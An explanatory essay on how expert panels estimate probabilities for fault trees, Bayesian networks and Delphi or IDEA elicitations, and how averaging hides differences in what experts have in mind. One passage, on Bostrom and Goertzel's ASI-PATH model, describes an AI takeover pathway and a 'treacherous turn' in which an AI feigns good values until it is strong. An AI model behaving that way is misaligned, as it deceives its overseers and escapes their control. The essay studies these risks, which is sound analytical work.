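# How structured risk models hide or reveal differences in analysts' mental models

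## Panels, risk models and what each analyst has in mind

A risk model is a written structure of events, causes and probabilities used to estimate some harm, such as a reactor accident, an outbreak or a flood. When records are too thin to supply the probabilities, a panel of analysts or experts usually estimates them. Panels have done this for nuclear plants, biosecurity and conservation, and lately for cyberattacks that AI systems might make easier. The practice assumes that everyone estimating a given probability has the same event in mind, but often they don't.

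Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely the cellars on a street are to flood in a heavy storm. Its diagram has a box labelled "pump fails", to which three surveyors assign probabilities of 5%, 15% and 40%. When they compare notes, they find that each meant something different by "fails", although on the form they had seemed to disagree about how good the pumps are. The surveyor who wrote 5% was thinking of the motor jamming, the one who wrote 15% had also counted power cuts, and the one who wrote 40% was thinking of a pump that runs but cannot keep up with the water.

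In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to estimate quantities, not probabilities, for 14 coming events on the Great Barrier Reef. One question concerned the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at Rib Reef. After the panel members had seen each other's answers, one changed an estimate of 60 to 0.6. Another, who had thought the reef was nearer to a different town, lowered theirs to 4. Two other questions, about the number of bleached reefs and the number of days with water above 28°C, proved ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording beforehand. The ambiguity seems to have caused much of the spread in the answers.

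### Mental models

The surveyors differed in their mental models. A mental model here is a person's own picture of what causes what in some part of the world, which the person uses to reason about it. Other writers use the term differently, and *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* (Doyle and Ford, 1997) reviews many of the alternatives.

In psychology the idea goes back to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people reason by running small working models of outside events in their heads. Philip Johnson-Laird later described something closer to a mental diagram, whose layout matches that of the situation. In system dynamics, a field that simulates organisations and other systems full of feedback, Jay Forrester saw mental models as fuzzy and liable to change within a single conversation, whereas Peter Senge meant deeply ingrained assumptions. John Sterman, in the same field,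 meant beliefs about the network of causes and effects in a system. In research on teams, a mental model may belong to a group. Lynam, Mathevet and colleagues (2012), in *Waypoints on a Journey of Discovery*, start from the broad definition "an internal representation of external reality" and list what it leaves unsettled, including whether such models are individual or collective, and whether people store them or make them up on the spot. Lynam and colleagues lean towards the view that people make them up on the spot, while Doyle and Ford prefer to keep the term for structures that last. Doyle and Ford also complain that large differences of opinion go unnoticed because everybody uses the same term, which is more or less what happened to the surveyors.

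The definition used here is closest to Sterman's. It applies to individuals, so a panel's members have mental models but the panel itself does not. It leaves open how lasting the picture is, a question with some practical importance. If people assemble the picture when someone asks them, the wording of the question and the boxes around it will help shape the picture. As Doyle and Ford caution, a diagram that a researcher draws from an interview is not the mental model itself, since people report their own thinking imperfectly and the researcher's ideas can influence the drawing.

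### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Three forms of risk model are common. All three consist of nodes, which are elements such as events, steps or quantities for which the panel must give values.

In a fault tree, the analyst writes the harm at the top and works back to its causes through gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For the cellar, "cellar floods" sits above an AND gate with two inputs, "water gets in" and "pump fails", and "pump fails" sits above an OR gate with the inputs "power cut" and "motor jams". If the probabilities are 20% for water getting in during a heavy storm, 10% for a power cut and 5% for a jam, and the three are independent, the pump fails with probability 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145. The cellar then floods with probability 0.20 × 0.145 = 0.029, or about 3%. The surveyor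 who was thinking of an overwhelmed pump will find no box for it at the bottom of this tree.

An event tree runs the other way, from a starting event forward through whatever may follow. After a storm arrives, water gets in or stays out, the pump works or fails, and somebody either notices in time to save the boiler or doesn't. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, so if half of all households would notice too late, the probability of losing the boiler is 0.20 × 0.145 × 0.5, or about 1.5%. Every probability is conditional on the path so far, so "pump fails" means "pump fails in a heavy storm, with water already coming in". The label on the box may well omit those conditions, in which case panel members have to infer them from the box's position in the tree.

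In a Bayesian network, arrows run from causes to effects, never in a loop, and each node has a table with a probability for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. This lets the analyst show that two events share a cause. Say that a quarter of heavy storms are severe. In a severe storm water gets in half the time and the power fails a quarter of the time; in the rest the figures are 10% and 5%. Averaged over all storms these are the same 20% and 10% as before, and the motor still jams 5% of the time. But now the cellar floods with probability

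0.25 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.95) + 0.75 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.043,

which is half as much again as the fault tree gave, because the power tends to fail on the very nights when the water comes in. (A careful analyst can build a shared cause into a fault tree too. Somebody has to think of it first.)

### How a panel supplies the numbers

Elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. In *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, a 1990 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Meyer and Booker distinguish three settings: a group that meets and talks, interviews with one expert at a time, and the Delphi procedure. The next step, aggregation, combines the experts' answers into one. Either the members talk until they agree on a figure, or an analyst computes one, usually a mean or a median. Meyer and Booker list questions "open to differing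 interpretations" among the common difficulties of elicitation.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the early 1950s. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes a procedure in which each member first answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers without names, typically the median and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Members then answer again, and may change their answers or keep them. After the last round (the fourth, in one of Dalkey's experiments), the organisers take the median as the group's answer. Some versions also share the members' reasons. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes one in which a moderator circulates the reasons and estimates without names.

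Classic Delphi thus has no open discussion. Written feedback replaces it and keeps out the dominant individuals, irrelevant chatter and pressure to conform that Dalkey thought discussion brings. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that answers usually converge from round to round. The meaning of this convergence is less clear when members see only medians and quartiles. The surveyor at 40% would learn that his estimate was high but not why, and he might lower it to 25% while still thinking about an overwhelmed pump. Khodyakov (2023) notes that Delphi panelists often want to engage with one another directly, to put the answers in context and perhaps resolve differences of perspective, and that modified versions of Delphi arose for this reason.

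The IDEA protocol is one of these modified versions. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better biosecurity decisions, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out its steps:

- Investigate: members clarify what each question means, look for evidence and give a first private estimate. For a probability they state the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, in that order, so that they don't fix on the best guess too early. Until the next step they may consult anyone they like except each other.
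- Discuss: members see everyone's estimates on a graph, under codenames. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers, asks what could make the true value high or low, and tightens definitions where needed.
- Estimate: each member gives a second estimate, again in private.
- Aggregate: an analyst combines the second estimates, in most applications by taking the mean.

Hemming and colleagues intend the discussion to clear up ambiguous language, bring out evidence and make people examine each other's reasoning, not to produce consensus, and members are free to go on disagreeing afterwards. In the first round of their worked example, the starfish question, every expert but one put the density at 0.5 or lower, but the exception raised the group mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The survey later found 0.14. The improvement is striking,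 but it is partly due to the choice of the mean, since the median would have been at or below 0.5 from the start. The protocol also makes the group discuss the odd answer, which matters more for this report than the improvement. Hemming and colleagues advise against simply dropping outliers and want the group to ask whether there is a good reason for them.

### Reading, belief and structure

The surveyors in the cellar could give different numbers for separate reasons, and a form that collects only numbers will not show which reasons apply.

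A reading is the event and conditions that a panel member takes a node to refer to. At lunch the surveyors found that they had answered different questions, which is a difference of reading. Suppose they now agree that "pump fails" means that the pump does not run when water comes in, whatever the reason. Two of them still give 10% and 20%, because one has mostly seen new pumps and the other has spent years working with rusty ones. This is a difference of belief, since they now understand the node the same way. Records of how such pumps have performed could in principle settle it.

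The third surveyor accepts the wording and both figures but objects to the diagram. He says the drains in this street back up in a storm and bring in more water than any pump can handle, and nothing in the model represents that. His difference with his colleagues is structural, meaning that they disagree about which causes exist or how they connect. It would remain even if all three wrote the same number in every box. Panels of specialists have such differences too. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021) describes a workshop on Australian forest fires at which separate groups drew diagrams of what drives a fire, one built around moisture and another around microclimate.

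The three kinds of difference can overlap. The third surveyor gave 40% because he read the box differently, but he read it that way because in his picture of the street the drains are the main problem and a working pump is little help. The person who misplaced Rib Reef had either pictured another stretch of water, which is a difference of reading, or held a false belief about the right one. It still helps to identify the kind of difference, because rewording the question will not settle a disagreement about rust, and more data on pumps will not add the drains to the diagram.

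### Factors and contributors

People who favour formal models often call them inclusive, which can mean that a model covers many factors and scenarios or that many people contribute to it. Neither guarantees the other, since one analyst can build a model with a hundred nodes and thirty people can spend a day discussing a single cause.

A written model can hold more factors than a mental one. Doyle and Ford limit a usable mental model to what short-term memory can hold, usually estimated at about seven chunks of information, while paper has no such limit. A written model can also reflect more people's views, depending on how the panel's answers are combined. Dalkey thought the most important merit of a statistical group answer was probably that it represents every member's opinion. In a meeting, he wrote, the person who talks most has a large influence, and there is "very little correlation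 between pressure of speech and knowledge".

Unstructured discussion has a different merit. Members choose the topic and the order and need not keep to the model's nodes, so they can raise a factor that the model leaves out. Missing such a factor can be serious. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British modellers advised the government that shielding vulnerable people would reduce deaths. But their models did not reflect how care homes work, and missed the danger from agency staff who moved between homes, because nobody who knew about it had contributed. More than 20,000 care-home residents died. Ian Hall, one of the modellers, said afterwards that plenty of people "could have told us this, if we'd asked them".

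Discussion may still fail to bring out what each analyst knows. Compliant members may give way to loud ones, and groups also dwell on information that everyone already has, which *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* lists among the reasons why they decide badly. If only one person knows about the drains, an open meeting may never get to them. Experiments on whether discussion improves estimates on balance have had mixed results.

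Formal models also take up time that people could spend talking. A node in a Bayesian network with four yes-or-no causes needs sixteen probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Hemming and colleagues advise against asking a panel more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so one such node can fill the day. They suggest dividing the questions among several groups when time is short, but then fewer people judge each node unless the organisers recruit more.

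Giving analysts an equal say in the numbers also doesn't give them an equal say in the diagram. According to *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, individual analysts usually choose a model's structure, without any of the safeguards that have become common for eliciting numbers. In one procedure for Bayesian networks, participants choose the structure together. They first draw their own causal maps, independently and anonymously, then agree on nodes and arrows with a facilitator's help, and only then fill in the probabilities. This adds time and cost. The paper proposes a fuller version of its own, but only as a suggestion until further research has compared the alternatives.

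## Why the same question can hide agreement or disagreement

Nobody could have told from the forms alone whether the surveyors disagreed about pumps or about what "fails" means. A little algebra shows why, and what other questions the form would need.

### Reading and belief in one formula

A panel member's answer is y = f(r), where r is the member's reading of the node and f represents the member's beliefs about the probability under every possible reading. The surveyor who wrote 5% read the node as "the motor jams". He would presumably have given a higher figure for "the pump stops for whatever reason". His f contains both figures, although he was asked for only one on the form.

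Two members, A and B, answer y_A = f_A(r_A) and y_B = f_B(r_B). To compare them, bring in a value that neither of them wrote down: f_A(r_B), the answer A would give if A read the node as B does. Subtracting this value and adding it back changes nothing, so

y_A − y_B = [f_A(r_A) − f_A(r_B)] + [f_A(r_B) − f_B(r_B)].

The left-hand bracket holds A's beliefs fixed and changes only the reading of the node, so it measures the part of the gap due to reading. The right-hand bracket uses B's reading of the node for both members, so any remaining difference is due to belief.

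Suppose the node represents the probability of success if a tool can do a particular task. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used similar wording in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create malware with the help of a language model (an AI system that produces text and code), assuming that a particular hacking exercise was the hardest the model could solve. They noticed that the experts were making slightly different assumptions. Among other things, the question didn't specify whether the model could solve the exercise once or consistently.

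The numbers in the table are invented. All four people think a tool that does the task every time helps more than one that has done it once.

| Panel | Member | Belief if "once" | Belief if "every time" | Reads the node as | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False disagreement | A | 30% | 60% | every time | 60% |
| False disagreement | B | 30% | 60% | once | 30% |
| False agreement | A | 25% | 45% | every time | 45% |
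| False agreement | B | 45% | 70% | once | 45% |

The members of the false-disagreement panel have identical beliefs, but their answers are 30 points apart. In the formula, the whole gap comes from how they read the question: (60 − 30) + (30 − 30) = 30 + 0. In the false-agreement panel, the two members disagree by 20 points, but their different readings happen to offset this, so their answers match: (45 − 25) + (25 − 45) = 20 − 20 = 0.

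Both panels have a mean answer of 45%, which doesn't match either panel's average belief under either reading of the question. Members of the false-disagreement panel believe 30% under one reading and 60% under the other. In the false-agreement panel, the average belief is 35% if the question means "once" and 57.5% if it means "every time".

The false agreement is probably more dangerous than the false disagreement, because nobody has a reason to look into it. In the IDEA protocol, the facilitator picks out contrasting answers for discussion, so members who wrote 60% and 30% would have to explain their answers and would have a fair chance of discovering the misunderstanding. Two members who both wrote 45% would give the facilitator no contrast to discuss. Delphi feedback without reasons might turn the false disagreement into a false agreement by drawing the members who wrote 60% and 30% towards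 45%.

Philosophers have long known about both cases. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts with William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk. James's companions argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about every movement and differ only over what "go round" means. Chalmers calls this a verbal dispute, or a partly verbal one if the people also disagree about the facts. He also mentions verbal agreement, where people seem to agree only because they interpret a key word differently. His examples involve people who accept or reject a sentence, but a panel gives numbers, so we can ask how much of the gap between them comes from different interpretations of a word.

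### What one number per person cannot tell

When a question has two possible readings, the form collects one number from each member, but the organisers don't know which reading the member used or what the member believes under each one. Answers of 60% and 30% fit the false disagreement in the table equally as well as they fit two people who both read "every time" and believe 60% and 30%. Those two people should compare their evidence, while the pair in the table should fix the wording. A larger panel doesn't help, because each new member adds one number and three unknowns.

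Survey researchers have the same difficulty. In *Anchoring Vignettes*, the political scientist Gary King imagines a healthy 25-year-old woman with a cold and a backache who rates her health as "fair", and a 90-year-old man who can barely get out of bed but rates his as "excellent". These two answers alone can't show whether she is less healthy or they are using the words differently. With anchoring vignettes, people also rate a few invented characters from short descriptions. If the woman rates a character lower than the man does, and both picture the character the same way, they are using the scale differently. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (2010) reports that having people rate the characters first also leads them to define the scale in a common way before they rate themselves.

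A more direct method for a panel is to ask each member for a value under each reading. In the false-disagreement panel, both members would then write 30% and 60%, and the disagreement would disappear. In the false-agreement panel, A would write 25% and 45% and B would write 45% and 70%, revealing gaps of 20 and 25 points. The organisers can then decide which reading the risk model needs and combine only the answers given under that reading.

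This is close to what Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. When people argue over what X is, he would replace the word with X1 and X2, one for each side's definition, and check whether they still disagree about either. One advantage is that members don't have to explain what they originally meant, which people often can't do well, and some may never have had a definite meaning in mind.

The sizes of the two parts, however, depend on whose beliefs are used to measure the effect of reading. The formula used A's. With B's, the false-agreement panel splits into 25 − 25, because moving from "once" to "every time" changes B's estimate by 25 points and A's by only 20. Economists face the same choice when they divide the wage gap between men and women into a part due to differences in characteristics such as experience, and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. According to Oaxaca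 and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, the analyst typically takes one group as the reference. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published a version of the method in 1955, used the average of the two groups, which here would give 22.5 − 22.5. She also had a version with a third term for the interaction. A claim that reading accounts for 20 points of a gap is therefore rough, but the gap under any one reading, such as 25% against 45% for "once", doesn't depend on the choice.

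A more serious limitation is that somebody has to list the readings. The experts in the study by Murray and colleagues also wanted to know what level of defence to assume, how proficient the average criminal group was with language models, and how long the group had to succeed. The wording also left unclear whether the model needed one attempt or several. If each of these five points had only two settings, the node would have 32 readings (2⁵), and no panel will supply a value for each.

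In *Eliciting Expert Judgment*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1983) concluded from fields that rely on asking questions, such as anthropology and survey research, that people have far more opportunities to misread a question than most of us suppose, and that the particular misreadings are hard to imagine in advance. People can sometimes notice and repair misreadings in conversation, but whoever writes a fixed questionnaire has to foresee them all. The agencies that checked the reef questions beforehand also missed ambiguities. It therefore seems wise to let a panel talk before anyone finalises the form.

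f_A(r_B) may also not always exist, because the formula assumes that A has a belief about a reading that A may never have considered. Fischhoff points out that surveyors have long known respondents will offer opinions even on nonexistent issues, perhaps because they feel they ought to have one. A may also make up the second value on the spot, as Lynam and colleagues suspect people do with mental models generally. The value may still be worth having, but A could have only just formed it, even if it looks confident.

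### Equal estimates with different causes

Even members who read a node the same way can agree on its value for incompatible reasons. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance that a plant will have to shut down next year at 20%, and they mean the same kind of shutdown. Ana thinks the danger is an old pump. Ben thinks the pump hardly matters, because a standby would take over, and he worries about an operator who works nights alone. Their mental models differ in structure, since only Ana's has an arrow from the pump to the shutdown.

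A form with one box for "plant shuts down" hides this difference. It doesn't show up in the formula either, because both brackets are zero. It appears when the panel answers a conditional question, such as how likely a shutdown would be if the plant fitted a new pump. Ana might then say 5%, while Ben stays at 20%. If they were asked about adding a second operator on the night shift, Ben might drop to 8% and Ana would stay at 20%. The difference matters to the owner, who was about to spend the maintenance budget based on the agreed 20%.

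The question has to ask about the effect of installing new pumps. If it asked only how often plants with new pumps shut down, Ben might lower his figure too, reasoning that a plant that can afford new pumps can probably afford a second operator.

A risk model with more than one node can reveal some of these differences without extra questions. If the diagram has separate boxes for the pump and the operator, Ana and Ben must put a number in each, which shows a disagreement that a single overall estimate would hide. But this works only for causes included in the diagram. If it includes the pump but not the operator, Ben has nowhere to put his main concern. He may write a low number for the pump, or he may stretch "pump fails" to cover the operator's mistakes, which turns a structural difference into a difference in how he and Ana read the label.

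Economists who study group decisions call agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs *spurious unanimity*. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates it with people choosing a voting rule. Some want an amendment to pass and believe that more than two thirds of the voters are on their side. The rest want it to fail and believe the same about their own side. Everybody therefore supports a two-thirds rule, although at least one camp is mistaken. The two camps would disagree if asked how the vote will go.

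Agreement can also hide knowledge that the members could have combined. Suppose three horses have run a race, an example similar to one in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020). One person knows only that horse 1 lost, and another knows only that horse 2 lost. Each gives horse 3 a 50% chance of having won, so the average is also 50%, even though together they know enough to be certain that horse 3 won. Multiplying their probabilities for each horse and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the right answer, because each person's zero rules out a horse. But this works only if the form collected probabilities for all three horses. One person's mistaken zero would also rule out a horse for everyone, so a short conversation would be safer.

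Many panels therefore ask members to write down a rationale for each estimate. Murray and colleagues published their panel's rationales. For the easiest exercise, where the chance of success without a language model was 25%, three experts in the same group ended on exactly 28%. One had written that the model would save preparation time but add little to skills the attacker probably already had, and another made much the same point. The third thought the model could very likely create similar malware, but that defenders would easily detect it. If detection got worse, the third expert would presumably have to raise the estimate, but it isn't obvious that the other two would. This evidence is thin because the experts wrote these rationales with their first estimates of 30%, 27% and 35%, and may have changed their minds during the discussion. Still, without the rationales, the three final estimates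 would have looked like a simple consensus.

### The time that nodes take

Extra values, conditional questions, rationales and nodes that make a model more inclusive all take time. Murray and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for each exercise. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss the estimates in their group (one minute per person in a group of five), and two and a half minutes to revise.

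On the same timetable, a risk model with 30 nodes takes 30 × 15 = 450 minutes, or 7.5 hours. Discussion takes up 2.5 of those hours, split into five minutes for each node. If the moderator keeps to the schedule, the panel has no time to discuss links between nodes, such as a storm that both lets in the water and cuts the power, or factors outside the model, such as the drains. Thirty nodes form 435 pairs, so even one minute on each pair would take another 7.25 hours. Most pairs don't need that minute, but the panel would have to talk a little to find out which ones do.

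Adding nodes to a day of fixed length quickly reduces the time for discussion. If each node needs at least ten minutes of private work, a 450-minute day leaves at most five minutes of discussion per node with 30 nodes, two and a half with 36, and none with 45.

The group could also drop four of the 30 nodes and use the hour this frees for members to say what they think the diagram has left out. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much those four nodes affect the result and whether the one person who knows about the drains speaks up.

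### Would finer nodes help?

A defender of detailed models could reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that the surveyors misunderstood each other because the box "pump fails" was vague. Splitting it into "motor jams", "power cut" and "water comes in faster than the pump can clear it" leaves much less to misread. Neighbouring boxes also help to define one another, since a surveyor who sees a separate box for power cuts will know not to count them under "motor jams".

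The reply works for the surveyors because their readings differed over which events to include. It works less well when the doubt concerns a condition that applies to every step. If nobody has said whether the tool does its task once or every time, dividing an attack into four steps raises the same doubt four times. Murray and colleagues had already narrowed their node by telling the experts to assume that the attacker had access to the model, could use it in any way, and had completed the earlier steps. Even so, two experts misread the question badly enough that the organisers excluded their answers, and only conversations after the workshop confirmed the mistake.

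Splitting a question into finer nodes may not make a misreading much less likely. If a member has a 20% chance of misreading one coarse node, and four finer nodes replace it, each with a 5% chance of a misreading, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, assuming the misreadings are independent. Each finer node therefore has to be about four times less likely to be misread just to keep the overall chance the same. Misreading a small node can also cause a large error, because when the analyst multiplies the steps together, one value that is half what it should be halves the result. Averaging the panel's answers node by node can add further problems.

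Finer questions may also produce agreement about the wrong thing. In another set of slides on *Anchoring Vignettes*, King sums up the effect of making survey questions more concrete as "more reliability, no more validity". People answer more consistently, but their answers don't measure what the researcher intended any better. This is a summary on a slide, not a finding, and it concerns large concepts such as freedom and health, which are harder to define than a pump. But Fischhoff makes a similar point about experts. They may answer a set of questions consistently simply because the questions impose one of several possible perspectives, and he cites evidence that experts find other perspectives harder to reach once they start thinking in terms of one model. Thirty nodes from one person's diagram could have this effect more strongly than three.

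It is often easier to specify a node's conditions in words than to split the node. A prompt for estimating attackers' success in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) names the type of attacker, the target and the step, and describes the exercise as the hardest that the language model "can solve consistently". This makes clear that solving the exercise once is not enough. But it doesn't define how often counts as "consistently", and the prompt warns that the model will still make errors. A threshold such as "at least nine attempts in ten" would be clearer.

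## What is lost when answers are averaged step by step

Once the members have filled in every node, the analyst has to combine their answers into one estimate of the harm. The analyst can average the answers at each node and run the averages through the model, or run each member's answers through the model separately and average the totals. The two methods can give quite different results, even when everyone interprets every node the same way.

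### Bostrom and Goertzel in one fault tree

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that an AI far more capable than people could well cause a global catastrophe. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who shares the general concern, disputed several core steps of the argument in 2015 and 2016. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, put their dispute into a fault tree, ASI-PATH (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence). At the top is the catastrophe, which happens only if all of these do:

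1. An AI that could improve itself until it far surpasses people is possible.
2. Somebody builds one, and it begins to improve itself.
3. Containment fails, and the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI fails to give itself safe goals.
6. Nothing, such as another AI, deters it from acting unsafely.

Every gate is an AND gate, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities. Baum and colleagues set the first, second and sixth to 1 because the parts of the dispute they examine concern only the other three.

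On containment, Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad values behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Goertzel doubts that a middling AI could keep up the pretence, because maintaining many lies soon becomes complicated. He expects it to give itself away while people can still switch it off. On the fourth node, Bostrom thinks it is much harder to build an AI with human values than one that wants to calculate digits of pi. Goertzel finds it more plausible that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard. On the fifth, Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds will converge on the same values, which might resemble ours.

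| Node | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Neither expert supplied these numbers. Baum and colleagues chose the probabilities to fit what the two had written, and the weights to reflect how convincing they themselves found each argument. They call the figures illustrative and say that they have low confidence in them. (They thank Goertzel for comments on a draft, which doesn't make the figures his.)

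The probability of catastrophe is 0.51 using Bostrom's column alone and 0.1 using Goertzel's. Weighting the two equally at every node gives 0.26, and the weights Baum and colleagues chose give 0.25. They think 0.25 is probably too high, since they would not really put the second node anywhere near 1. They add that both experts could be wrong, and that other plausible positions could put the result almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

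The two columns are close on containment because containing an AI depends on how fast it improves as well as on spotting its bad values early. Baum and colleagues put a weight of 0.9 on Goertzel's side here, partly because the AI systems of the time could recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people with lies. That reason dates from 2017 and would need rechecking today, though reversing the two weights only raises the total from 0.25 to 0.29.

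Even this careful paper defines its containment node in two ways. It introduces the node as the probability that the AI is contained, but elsewhere uses the same number as the probability that containment fails. A panel member who shared Bostrom's view but followed the first definition would write 0.4 instead of 0.6.

### Multiplying averages or averaging products

To get the 0.26, Baum and colleagues averaged the two experts' estimates at each node and multiplied the averages (0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 = 0.259). Averaging the experts' overall estimates gives (0.513 + 0.100) / 2, or about 0.307. This is almost five percentage points higher, although the experts' judgments are the same in both calculations.

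The gap can be much wider. Suppose two surveyors, Clara and Dev, assess the cellar, which floods only if water gets in and the pump fails. Clara thinks the walls will probably leak but the pump is reliable, so she writes 0.9 for "water gets in" and 0.1 for "pump fails". Dev thinks the walls are sound but the pump will probably fail, so he writes 0.1 and 0.9. Each of them puts the chance of a flood at 0.09. But averaging their answers at each node gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the panel's estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, nearly three times the figure both surveyors reached.

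For two members and two nodes, it is easy to work out the size of the gap. If Clara's answers are a₁ and b₁ and Dev's are a₂ and b₂, then

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)/2 − [(a₁ + a₂)/2] × [(b₁ + b₂)/2] = (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4.

The right-hand side is zero if the two members agree on either node. Multiplying the averages gives a lower figure than averaging the totals if one member is higher on both nodes, as Bostrom is throughout ASI-PATH, and a higher figure if each is higher on a different node. Here the right-hand side is 0.8 × (−0.8) / 4 = −0.16, or 0.09 − 0.25. Giving one member more weight, say for better past performance, shrinks this gap but removes it only if that member gets all the weight.

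The figure of 0.25 may be defensible. It is the average of four equally weighted possibilities: Clara is right about both nodes (0.09), Dev is right about both (0.09), Clara is right about the water and Dev about the pump (0.81), or the other way round (0.01). Nobody on the panel holds the view that gives 0.81, but if Clara specialises in damp and Dev in pumps, it may be the best view available, and the owner should be alarmed. Averaging the two totals would then hide the danger, since both are 0.09.

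Baum and colleagues mix the two experts in much the same way, siding mostly with Goertzel on the third and fourth nodes and with Bostrom on the fifth. Someone who sided with them entirely on those nodes would get 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.19. This is a reasonable opinion, although neither expert holds it. It therefore matters whether a person's answers depend on each other. If Clara's two answers come from separate bits of knowledge, the analyst can reasonably accept one and reject the other. But Goertzel's answers about learning values and about convergence may both come from a single picture of how minds develop. If that picture is right, both answers are right, and the combinations that use only one of them deserve less weight.

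The choice between averaging members' totals and averaging their answers at each step matters more in longer chains. If six nodes are joined by AND gates, and one panel member writes 0.9 at each while another writes 0.3, their totals are 0.53 and 0.0007, which average about 0.27. Averaging at each node first gives 0.6⁶, or about 0.05. An analyst who divides a model into more steps to be more inclusive can therefore lower the panel's estimate without anyone becoming more optimistic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe also has six premises, so the same caution applies to averaging people's answers premise by premise.

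### Majorities that contradict themselves

The same problem arises in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. She is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
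|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. The defendant is not liable if the court votes on the conclusion, but she is liable if it votes on each condition and applies the law to the results.

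With three conditions, majority votes on each condition can contradict a unanimous vote on the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three workers who will give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, yet all three workers vote against the purchase. Clara and Dev's unanimous view of the total is lost in the same way when the analyst works from their separate answers.

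List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule doesn't solve this problem in general. A group might want a rule that accepts any combination of rational opinions, counts everybody equally, and decides each proposition only by the votes on that proposition, in the same way for all of them. No such rule can always deliver complete and consistent verdicts when the questions include two conditions and their combination. Requiring a two-thirds majority, for example, doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later version of the result, in which the only rule left is to adopt one fixed member's opinions on everything.

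A group therefore has to give something up. It could require near-unanimity, but then it may leave many questions undecided. More practically, it can vote on the conditions and derive the conclusion from those votes, though this sometimes overrules what most members think about the conclusion. An analyst who averages a fault tree node by node makes a similar choice, because nobody's opinion about the top box counts directly.

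But people do not always know most about the bottom boxes. As List and Pettit observe, people differ over which propositions to treat as premises. A neighbour who has lived on the street for forty years may know that cellars there flood in about one in thirty storms, but have only a vague idea about pumps. She could sensibly estimate the figure for the pump by working backwards from the total. If the form has no box for the total, the panel loses her knowledge of how often the cellars flood.

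List and Pettit's proof concerns yes-or-no judgments, and they expressly set degrees of confidence aside. According to *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, the same kinds of conditions that allow only dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments lead to averaging when people give probabilities. So a panel can average its members' probabilities without contradicting itself, as long as it averages the total as well as the nodes. Clara and Dev's panel would then give 50% for water getting in, 50% for the pump failing and 9% for both.

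Those three figures are consistent, but they imply that if water gets in, the pump fails with probability 0.09 / 0.50, or 18%. Clara and Dev each think the two events are independent, but the averaged figures make them dependent. This is because if water does get in, Clara was probably right about the house, and she trusts the pump. An analyst could make the tree give 9% by entering 50% and 18%, but no member of the panel gave 18% as an estimate.

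### A path that ASI-PATH leaves out

This arithmetic assumes that the members accept the diagram. Baum and colleagues point out an implication of Goertzel's position that fits poorly into their diagram. If superintelligent minds converge on the same values, an AI's values may change from bad to good, but also from good to bad. Goertzel allows that the universal values might be abstract enough to cover value systems we would find abhorrent.

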